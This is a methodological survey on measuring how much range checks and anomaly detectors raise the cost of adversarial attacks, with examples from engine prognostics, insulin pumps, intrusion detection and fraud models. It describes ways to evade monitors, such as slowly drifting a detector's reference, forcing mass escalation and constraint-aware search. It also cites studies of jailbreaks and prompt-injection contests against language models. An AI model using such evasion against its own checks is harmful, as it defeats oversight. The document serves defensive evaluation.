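Slow drift is a problem for other systems too. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who adds a slowly growing error to a drone's motion sensors. At first the error is small enough that the drone keeps flying steadily.

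### How much history should the check remember?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can drag a reference based on past data. Their detector rejects any point more than a distance r from the average of the data it remembers. If it remembers n points and replaces old ones as new ones arrive, an attacker who supplies i points in a row can move the average by

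r × i / n.

If the detector keeps 100 points in memory, an attacker needs 300 points to move the average by three times r. If it never discards old points, each new point moves the average less than the one before, and the same shift takes at least 100 × (e³ − 1), or about 1,900 points. But such a detector also adjusts slowly when normal behaviour changes.

The attacker can move the average much less when honest data keep arriving. If a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker and the detector accepts all the honest ones, the expected shift in the average is at most r × ν / (1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies a fifth of the data, this limit is a quarter of r. ConfGuard's patient attacker controls every new window, so no honest predictions move the reference back.

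Updating the reference less often can limit the drift. When Arunkumar and colleagues updated it only at an inspection every 25 cycles, the patient attacker's success rate fell from 63.8% to 48.0%, and the share of clean windows sent to a human stayed at 2.7%. With updates every 50 cycles, the attacker succeeded 65.5% of the time, more than against the original check, because the reference had become too old to describe the engine well. The researchers conclude that a full solution needs a reference the attacker cannot alter, such as a condition a person has verified.

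ConfGuard uses past predictions to set its limits but doesn't add up small deviations from them, so it is a stateless test in the terms of Urbina and colleagues. Their results suggest that a CUSUM test, which does add up deviations, might catch a long series of predictions that are all just above the lower limit. Nobody has tried this on ConfGuard, and it might cause more false alarms there than in the water tank. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so an ordinary prediction error can persist for a long time and build up in the total.

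### What a stricter threshold costs

An operator can also lower the alarm threshold, which reduces how far the attacker can move in one step but sends more clean windows to a human. Arunkumar and colleagues priced each escalation at $45, for half an hour of a planner's time. The table assumes a history of five predictions, the patient attacker, and slightly looser thresholds than the first comparison.

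| Target for clean escalations | Alarm threshold (cycles) | Actual rate | Added cost per decision | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.2 | 3.0% | $1.33 | 86.8% |
| 10% | 15.2 | 6.4% | $2.90 | 84.0% |
| 20% | 10.8 | 16.5% | $7.44 | 77.5% |

Moving from the threshold in the first row to the stricter one in the last adds $6.11 to the cost of each decision and lowers the attacker's success rate by 9.3 percentage points. Needless maintenance costs $200 in the study, so the stricter threshold saves about $19 per attacked decision, ignoring downtime. It would recover its cost only if roughly a third of decisions about healthy engines were attacked. A lower threshold makes each step smaller, but a patient attacker can take more steps.

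### Forcing the system to call for help

An attacker may instead try to trigger so many alarms that nearly every decision goes to a human, making the automated system useless. In the ConfGuard experiments, a change designed for this purpose forced escalation on 96.1% of queries when the history held 30 predictions and 98.8% when it held five. If each escalation costs $45, the 96.1% rate costs an average of about $43 per query. In 2010, Kloft and Laskov described an attacker with the same goal, who sends so much nonsense data that the operator turns the detector off.

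Forced escalation is easy to notice. If clean engines rarely send more than 5% of their windows to a human, a rate of 96% across a whole fleet is strong evidence of an attack or a serious fault. But detecting the attack doesn't restore the service. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting how many escalations each engine can cause, but they haven't tested this. The system would also need a rule for suspicious windows beyond the limit. If that rule let them through, an attacker could disable the check by using up the limit.

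How a system responds to an alarm therefore matters as much as how often it raises one. In 2016, Urbina and colleagues called the response to alarms one of the biggest open problems. They mention an earlier controller that stopped using its sensors when it detected an attack and relied on a model instead. Its designers made sure that a false alarm could never lead it into an unsafe state.

### KnowSafe looks ahead

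*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar principle to automated insulin delivery. The system sits between the controller and the pump and predicts the patient's glucose up to two hours ahead. If the prediction leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the system replaces the controller's commands with a series of corrective doses. It intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% of simulations that were safe to begin with, and none of these interventions created a new danger.

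KnowSafe also limits how fast glucose should change, to a fall of at most 5 mg/dL or a rise of at most 3 mg/dL in five minutes. It uses these limits to keep its predictions and recovery plans realistic, not to reject sensor readings. If they were used to reject readings, an attacker would need 54 readings, or four and a half hours, to raise a reported level from 90 to 250 mg/dL. But the check would also reject many genuine readings, because glucose often rises faster than this after a meal, and the simulations included no meals.

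In the main tests, the attacker tampers with the controller and the sensor readings are trustworthy. One version of this attacker knows how KnowSafe works and avoids any action that would raise an alarm. KnowSafe kept glucose between 70 and 180 in every simulation, while a comparison system that predicted only one step ahead failed in 5,026 of 6,545 simulations. An attack that seems harmless over the next five minutes can still lead to danger within two hours, so predicting further ahead gives a stealthy attacker fewer ways to cause harm undetected.

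That result depends on unfalsified readings, and ConfGuard's attacker would falsify them. Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller test with falsified readings, using a CUSUM detector in front of KnowSafe. When the detector raised an alarm, the system estimated the patient's current state from earlier trusted readings. KnowSafe then prevented 88.7% of dangerous outcomes, compared with 92.8% when the readings were unfalsified. Attacks designed to stay below the detector's threshold, including one that added small errors over a long period, did not cause unsafe glucose levels. The study doesn't give the size of those errors, so we can't easily judge how close this attacker came to the worst case.

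## What experiment would measure the extra cost?

An experiment to measure the extra cost would attack the same model on the same inputs with and without the check, and would include at least one attacker who knows about the check. Many of the experiments so far lack a comparison that a defender would need. The glucose and reactor studies never ran the same attacks without limits, and other studies tested a check only against attackers who ignored it.

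### A paired design

The tester starts by choosing inputs that the model gets right and the check accepts. Otherwise, the results would count attacks as stopped by the check even when it already rejects the genuine input. The tester then runs every attack on all of these inputs, with the same random seeds and computing budget. A budget set in queries and gradient computations is fairer than one set in seconds, because running time also depends on the hardware.

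At least three attackers should face the check:

- an unaware attacker, who ignores the limits and fails whenever a value is out of range
- an attacker who uses post-hoc clipping
- a constraint-aware attacker

As with the capped image attacks, the baseline without the check should count an input as vulnerable if any of these searches fooled the model on it.

The last two attackers need to know the limits or estimate them, so each should be tested with only the published limits, then with 1%, 5%, 25% and all of the normal data. The small amounts matter because 5% of the records was enough to hide most of the sabotage in the simulated water network. Each sample should be a continuous stretch of records, since an attacker with access for a week would record that week rather than random moments from a whole year. Testing several stretches of each length would show how much the results depend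 on which stretch the attacker happens to record.

The tester has to compare checks at the same false alarm rate, because any check can stop more attacks by rejecting more inputs of every kind. Measuring that rate takes more data than running the attacks does. If a check rejects 2 of 200 genuine inputs, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 3.6%. If it rejects 100 of 10,000, the plausible range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The genuine inputs used to measure the rate should be separate from the ones the tester used to set the limits.

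### What to record

| Outcome | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | for each input, the smallest successful change with the check divided by the smallest without it |
| Success | the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds, at many different budgets |
| Effort | queries and seconds until the first success |
| Data | the smallest sample of normal data that gives, say, 90% of the success possible with all of it |
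| Damage | the most harm that an accepted input causes |

If the tester finds an attack that works without the check but none that works with it, the ratio for that input is unknown but large. The median ratio can still be computed as long as this happens on fewer than half of the inputs, whereas an average would have to leave those inputs out.

Attacks with the same success rate at one budget can take very different amounts of effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two language models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other refuses nine times first, yet both have a 100% attack success rate after ten attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent, and find how much computation an attack needs to reach 50% success. If an attack doesn't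 reach 50% within the budget, they record the amount as infinite. The same method would work for a range check, with one curve for each attacker.

The tester also needs to track which records each rate is calculated on. *JevBreak* (2026), which tests how easily an attacker can force a chosen answer from seven AI systems, measures attack success only on records that the system first answered correctly. But it measures accuracy under attack on all 240 records, to allow a direct comparison with accuracy on unaltered data. Measuring attack success on all the records too could make a model that was often wrong before the attack look easy to attack.

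### A case with 200 inputs

Suppose an attack succeeds on 180 of 200 inputs without a check. The tester adds a range check and runs the same attack again, and only 60 of the altered inputs both pass the check and fool the model. The check reduces that attack's successes by 120 out of 180, or 67%. An attacker who accounts for the check succeeds on 165 inputs, a reduction of only 15 out of 180, or 8%.

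To judge whether the 8% could be due to chance, the tester needs the results for each input, not only the totals. Suppose the results for each input are as follows.

| | Succeeds with the check | Fails with the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the check | 163 | 17 | 180 |
| Fails without the check | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 19 inputs on which the outcome changed. If the check made no difference and the changes came from luck in the search, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would then be about 0.07%, so luck is a poor explanation.

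The success rate falls by 7.5 percentage points. For b changes in one direction and c in the other among n inputs, the standard error of this difference is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which is 2.1 percentage points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from 3.4 to 11.6 points. If the tester had treated the results as two unrelated groups of 200 inputs, it would run from 0.8 to 14.2 points. Pairing gives a more precise answer because easy inputs are easy in both conditions and hard ones are hard in both.

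*JevBreak* reports a 95% Wilson interval for each success rate, which works well for a single percentage. In this example, the intervals would overlap, at about 85–93% without the check and 77–87% with it, even though the paired test shows a clear difference.

The attack succeeded on two inputs only with the check, which shows that the search without the check missed adversarial examples for them. Adding these inputs to the baseline gives 182 vulnerable inputs without the check and 165 with it, a reduction of 9.3%. If there had been 15 such inputs instead of two, with the same totals of 180 and 165, the corrected reduction would be 15%, and the tester would have good reason to distrust the original search.

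These statistics can't correct for testing the wrong attacker. The 67% reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 73%, far above 8%. The interval describes how the result might vary with a different selection of inputs under the same attack.

### Why failed attempts must stay in the data

Measuring effort is harder than measuring success, because some attacks don't succeed within the budget. If the budget is 1,000 queries and an attack fails, statisticians call the result censored, meaning the tester knows only that success would have taken more than 1,000 queries, if it was possible at all.

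Leaving these cases out can reverse the result. In this example, an attacker tries five inputs with a limit of 1,000 queries each.

| | Queries until success | Average over successes | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 100, 200, 300, 800, 900 | 460 | 460 |
| With the check | 150, 250, 400, and two failures | 267 | 933 |

Each of the three attacks that still work takes longer than before. But the average over successful attacks falls from 460 to 267, because the check stopped the two attacks that were already slow. A tester who looked only at successful attacks would conclude that the check had made attacks faster.

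*LLMail-Inject*, a 2025 study of a contest to manipulate an AI email assistant, reports that teams needed an average of 506 attempts to beat a detector based on a language model and 89 to beat a text classifier. These averages include only teams that eventually succeeded at a given level, so the real difference in effort could be larger or smaller.

The last column of the table uses a formula from *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots over several turns:

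cost per success = average effort per attempt / success rate

With the check, the attacker uses 2,800 queries on five inputs, or 560 each, and succeeds on 60% of them. Dividing 560 by 0.6 gives about 933 queries per success. *TRACE* then divides this figure by the one without the defence, which gives a ratio of about 2 here. This measure suits an attacker who doesn't care which inputs succeed, such as a fraudster with many stolen cards. Someone who wants to harm one particular patient can't make up for a failure by attacking another.

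The ratio also depends on when the attacker gives up. With a limit of 400 queries, the check would leave the success rate at 60%, and the number of queries per success would rise only from about 467 to 533.

### How survival analysis handles them

Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. With survival analysis, they can use these patients' data without guessing when the patients will die. In a study of attacks, an input "survives" until an attack on it succeeds.

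The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of inputs that have not been successfully attacked by each query count. Each time an attack succeeds, the method multiplies the current share by the fraction of inputs still under attack for which the attack did not succeed at that count. If one of the two failed runs in the example had stopped after 300 queries because the computer crashed, its input would count as under attack up to 300 queries and be left out of later calculations.

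1. At 150 queries, one of five inputs falls, so the surviving share is 4/5, or 80%.
2. At 250, one of the remaining four falls, and 80% × 3/4 leaves 60%.
3. At 300, the crashed run leaves the count, but the share stays at 60%.
4. At 400, one of the last two falls, and 60% × 1/2 leaves 30%.

The estimated success rate by 400 queries is therefore 70%. Counting the crash as a failure would give 60%, and deleting that run would give 75%. The method is valid only if the reason a run stops is unrelated to how hard the input is to attack. If the attack program stops early on inputs where it seems unlikely to succeed, the estimate will be too high.

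Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, applied survival analysis to attacks on image classifiers. They describe the process with a hazard rate h(t), which is the rate of successful attacks at time t among inputs that have survived so far. The share surviving beyond time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

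To summarise the effect of a check in one number, a tester could fit an accelerated failure time model. It assumes that the check slows down every attack by the same factor φ:

S with the check at time t = S without it at time t / φ.

If φ is 2, the same share of inputs survives 1,000 queries with the check as survives 500 without it. The fitting program picks the φ that makes the data most probable. A successful attack contributes the probability density at the time of success, and a failed one contributes the probability that the input survives at least until the attack stopped. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits both this kind of model and Cox models to conversations with language models. In a Cox model, a factor multiplies the hazard rate instead of the time.

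A single factor doesn't describe a range check well if the check makes some attacks impossible. The survival curve then levels off above zero, and more search time doesn't bring it down to its level without the check. The tester should report both the share of inputs that survive the whole search and how much the check delays attacks on the rest.

The choice between seconds and queries also affects the result. In *TRASHFIRE*, deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer per prediction. *Survival of the Cheapest* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) compared graphics processors and found that Nvidia's L4 increased survival time by about 20% over the V100. Prediction time was about as strong an indicator of survival as the size of the attacker's change. If the tester counted only seconds, a slow check would likewise look protective even if it blocked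 nothing.

*Survival of the Cheapest* assumes that all 100 images in a trial take equally long to attack, although it acknowledges that some are probably easier. In a test of a range check, this assumption would hide the differences between inputs, which matter most to the tester. An input already close to a limit may become much harder to attack, while one in the middle of the range may be no harder than before, so the experiment should time the attack on each input separately.

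### How to recognise a weak search

The comparison depends on a strong constraint-aware attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all had already faced adaptive attacks, yet the team got around all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the original evaluations used. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

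They also found that some attacks optimized the wrong objective. They call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. A loss that measures only the model's error is inconsistent when there is a check, because the input that maximizes it may fail the check. Even a perfect search would then return a failed attack. For range checks, limiting the search to inputs that pass solves this. A learned detector is harder to handle and may need its own term in the loss.

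Several results would reveal a weak search:

- Success rises when the limits get tighter. The true risk cannot rise, as Shirian and colleagues point out for their caps on each pixel value.
- A larger perturbation budget or more computing time lowers success, or success is still climbing quickly when the search ends.
- An attack that must produce one particular wrong answer succeeds more often than one that may produce any wrong answer.
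- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same model.
- Success stays well below 100% when there is no perturbation budget. The attacker could then replace the whole input with a genuine one from another class, which the check would normally accept.

A search can pass all of these tests and still be weak, so it also helps to try several different attacks and keep the best result for each input. Doing so can change the conclusion. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested filters that clean suspicious text before it reaches a model. With an average attack template, one filter reduced the success rate from 23% to 18%, a relative cut of 22%. When the attacker could pick the best of 34 templates for each item, the same filter reduced the rate from 87% to 84%, a relative cut of only 3%. A second filter cut the rate by 43% with an average template and by 38% with the best one, so some defences remain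 useful even when the attacker can choose.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which would make skilled labour a large part of the cost. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested this by asking language models to break published image defences on their own, and found the task hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so a tester today could reasonably include an AI agent among the attackers and give it the code for the check.

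### AURORA and the cost in seconds

The November 2026 test of AURORA comes close to part of this design. Silva and colleagues attacked a model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. They ran existing attacks on 1,000 records, with and without a repair step that rounds values that must be whole numbers and selects exactly one value for each categorical feature. They also ran A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data that needs clean examples. The table shows results for attackers who would accept any wrong answer. The last column is the total time divided by the number of changed predictions.

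| Attack | Treatment of the rules | Predictions changed | Total seconds | Seconds per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | ignored | 68.8% | 420 | 0.61 |
| Boundary Attack | repaired afterwards | 9.4% | 422 | 4.5 |
| HopSkipJump | ignored | 81.8% | 193 | 0.24 |
| HopSkipJump | repaired afterwards | 42.9% | 196 | 0.46 |
| A2PM | built in | 89.2% | 0.17 | 0.0002 |

Repairing the inputs adds at most 2% to the total running time, but the rules appear to increase the time per success about sevenfold for Boundary Attack and twofold for HopSkipJump. A2PM was more than a thousand times faster than either, and it changed more predictions with the rules applied than the other two did without them. These rules barely hinder an attacker who has A2PM and some clean data.

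The true vulnerability without the rules must therefore be at least 89.2%, so both original attacks searched poorly. Boundary Attack also fails another of the tests above, because with repair it changed 10.9% of predictions when it had to produce one particular answer but only 9.4% when any wrong answer would do.

AURORA calls the repaired attacks "constrained", but in this test the repair happened only after each attack had finished. In the paired design, these attacks belong to the clipping attacker, and only A2PM resembles a constraint-aware one. Silva and colleagues suggest that future work enforce the rules at every step. Their timing also excludes the work of collecting clean data and setting up A2PM, which may be most of A2PM's cost.

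AURORA's overall robustness score runs from 0 to 100. The model scored 83 against the original attacks and 65 against the repaired attacks and A2PM. The first score is high because AURORA gives almost no weight to unrealistic inputs. Both scores average all the attacks, including one that never succeeded. When AURORA counted only the most effective attack for each goal, the scores were 73 and 13. The 13 is the most useful of the four numbers because a real attacker would choose the best method available.

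### FraudBench and the choice of protocol

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, kept the data, model, perturbation budget and random seeds the same and changed only the treatment of the rules. They used CAPGD, the gradient attack for tables described earlier, to attack neural networks on three financial datasets with such rules. A fourth dataset had no meaningful rules and served as a control, where filtering made no difference, as expected.

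The table gives the average number of altered records that changed the model's prediction and obeyed all the rules.

| Data | Filter afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair, with some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online transactions | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov card transactions | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, a tester who only filtered the results would have found fewer than four valid attacks, while an attacker who recalculated the monthly instalment after every step had thousands. Zeng and colleagues also report PR-AUC, a score for how well the model ranks the rare cases it is meant to detect above the others. It fell from 0.308 to 0.105 under attack whether or not the attacker obeyed the rules, so by that measure the rules did not weaken the attack.

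The last column holds constant the features that an attacker could not realistically change, such as credit bureau records. A perfect attacker could not find more valid attacks with fewer features to change, yet the number for loans rose from 2,071 to 2,832. This is probably because the repair step corrected only the instalment formula. More than a fifth of its outputs still broke some other rule, which holding the features involved constant would have prevented. The middle column's figure of 2,071 is therefore too low, and the true number without the restriction is at least 2,832.

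The small numbers for the two transaction datasets may also understate the risk. The budget lets each value move by at most 0.1, and the repair step selects the category whose column has the highest value. The original category's column can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and the others can rise only from 0 to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. An attacker who could switch categories would have more options than this test allowed.

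The protocol also changed which model looked safest. Under a black-box attack on the IEEE-CIS data, the neural network had the best PR-AUC of three models when invalid records counted, and XGBoost, a decision-tree method, had the worst. Filtering out those records reversed their positions. Zeng and colleagues did not run the rule-aware version of this attack, so it isn't known which model would do best against an attacker who follows the rules.

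*FraudBench* also tests clipping, which is similar to a range check and limits every numerical value to within three standard deviations of its average. Against the attacker in the last column, clipping lowered PR-AUC from 0.412 to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov, and left it at 0.105 on loans. Adversarial training raised all three scores. Clipping had little chance of helping, because the attack could move each value by only a tenth of a standard deviation and would rarely cross a limit. It may have hurt because some genuine frauds have extreme values. Zeng and colleagues don't report how the clipped model performs without an attack, so the cause is uncertain.

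### Would a higher cost deter an attacker?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders could protect a system by making attacks expensive, not only by making them fail. Whether that works depends on how much the attack already costs. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports a training method that made attacks 10.6 times as hard, by its own measure of how hard each feature is to change. In *JevBreak*, a typical successful attempt to force a wrong answer cost between 0.2 and 2 cents. If the price rose by the same factor, 2 cents would become about 21 cents, which would deter hardly anyone who stood to gain from the wrong answer.

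A useful measure would therefore compare the attacker's cost with the attacker's gain. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models attackers who have a fixed financial budget, and attackers who gain more from some successes than from others. A fraudster might spend $50 to get a $5,000 payment approved but not a $20 one. A check that adds $30 to the cost of every attack would then stop many small frauds and none of the large ones. *FraudBench* has no such prices. Its perturbation budget treats a change to a loan's size and a change to the borrower's income as equally difficult if both are the same number of standard deviations.

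Someone who finds the model too hard to fool may also attack something else. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most deployed systems have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial examples. Anyone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware authors can already hide their programs with standard packing tools. White-box attacks usually require a break-in first. One study they cite found that attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

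They support this with a simple calculation. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and all errors are equally harmful. A robust model is then worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%, even if training it takes no extra computation. They note that in practice, robust training can require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

A range check is much cheaper to build than a robust model, and Raff and colleagues recommend hand-written rules around a model as one way to avoid needing a robust one. But a check still causes false alarms. If a share p of inputs are attacks, the check prevents a share s of them from succeeding, and it rejects a share f of genuine inputs, it pays for itself when

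p × s × (cost of a successful attack) > (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm).

In the case with 200 inputs, s is 7.5% against the constraint-aware attacker. If p and f are both 1%, the check is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs at least 13 times as much as a false alarm. Against the unaware attacker, s is 60%, and the check appears worthwhile if an attack costs at least 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. A defender who tested only the unaware attacker could therefore install a check that costs more than it saves.

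For an insulin app, a fatal overdose is far more than 13 times as bad as a rejected reading, so even a small reduction could justify the check. Raff and colleagues exempt governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products from their advice, because these organisations face attackers who are persistent or stand to gain a great deal. They also describe an antivirus product that attackers could study at home, which made robust training one of the few workable defences.

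The share of inputs that are attacks is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Raff and colleagues suggest having people review a random sample of the model's decisions. If a sample of 3,000 included no attacks, and the reviewers would have recognised one, the true share would probably be below 0.1%. At 0.1%, with the same check and the same 1% of false alarms, a successful attack would have to do at least 133 times as much harm as a false alarm for the check to be worthwhile.
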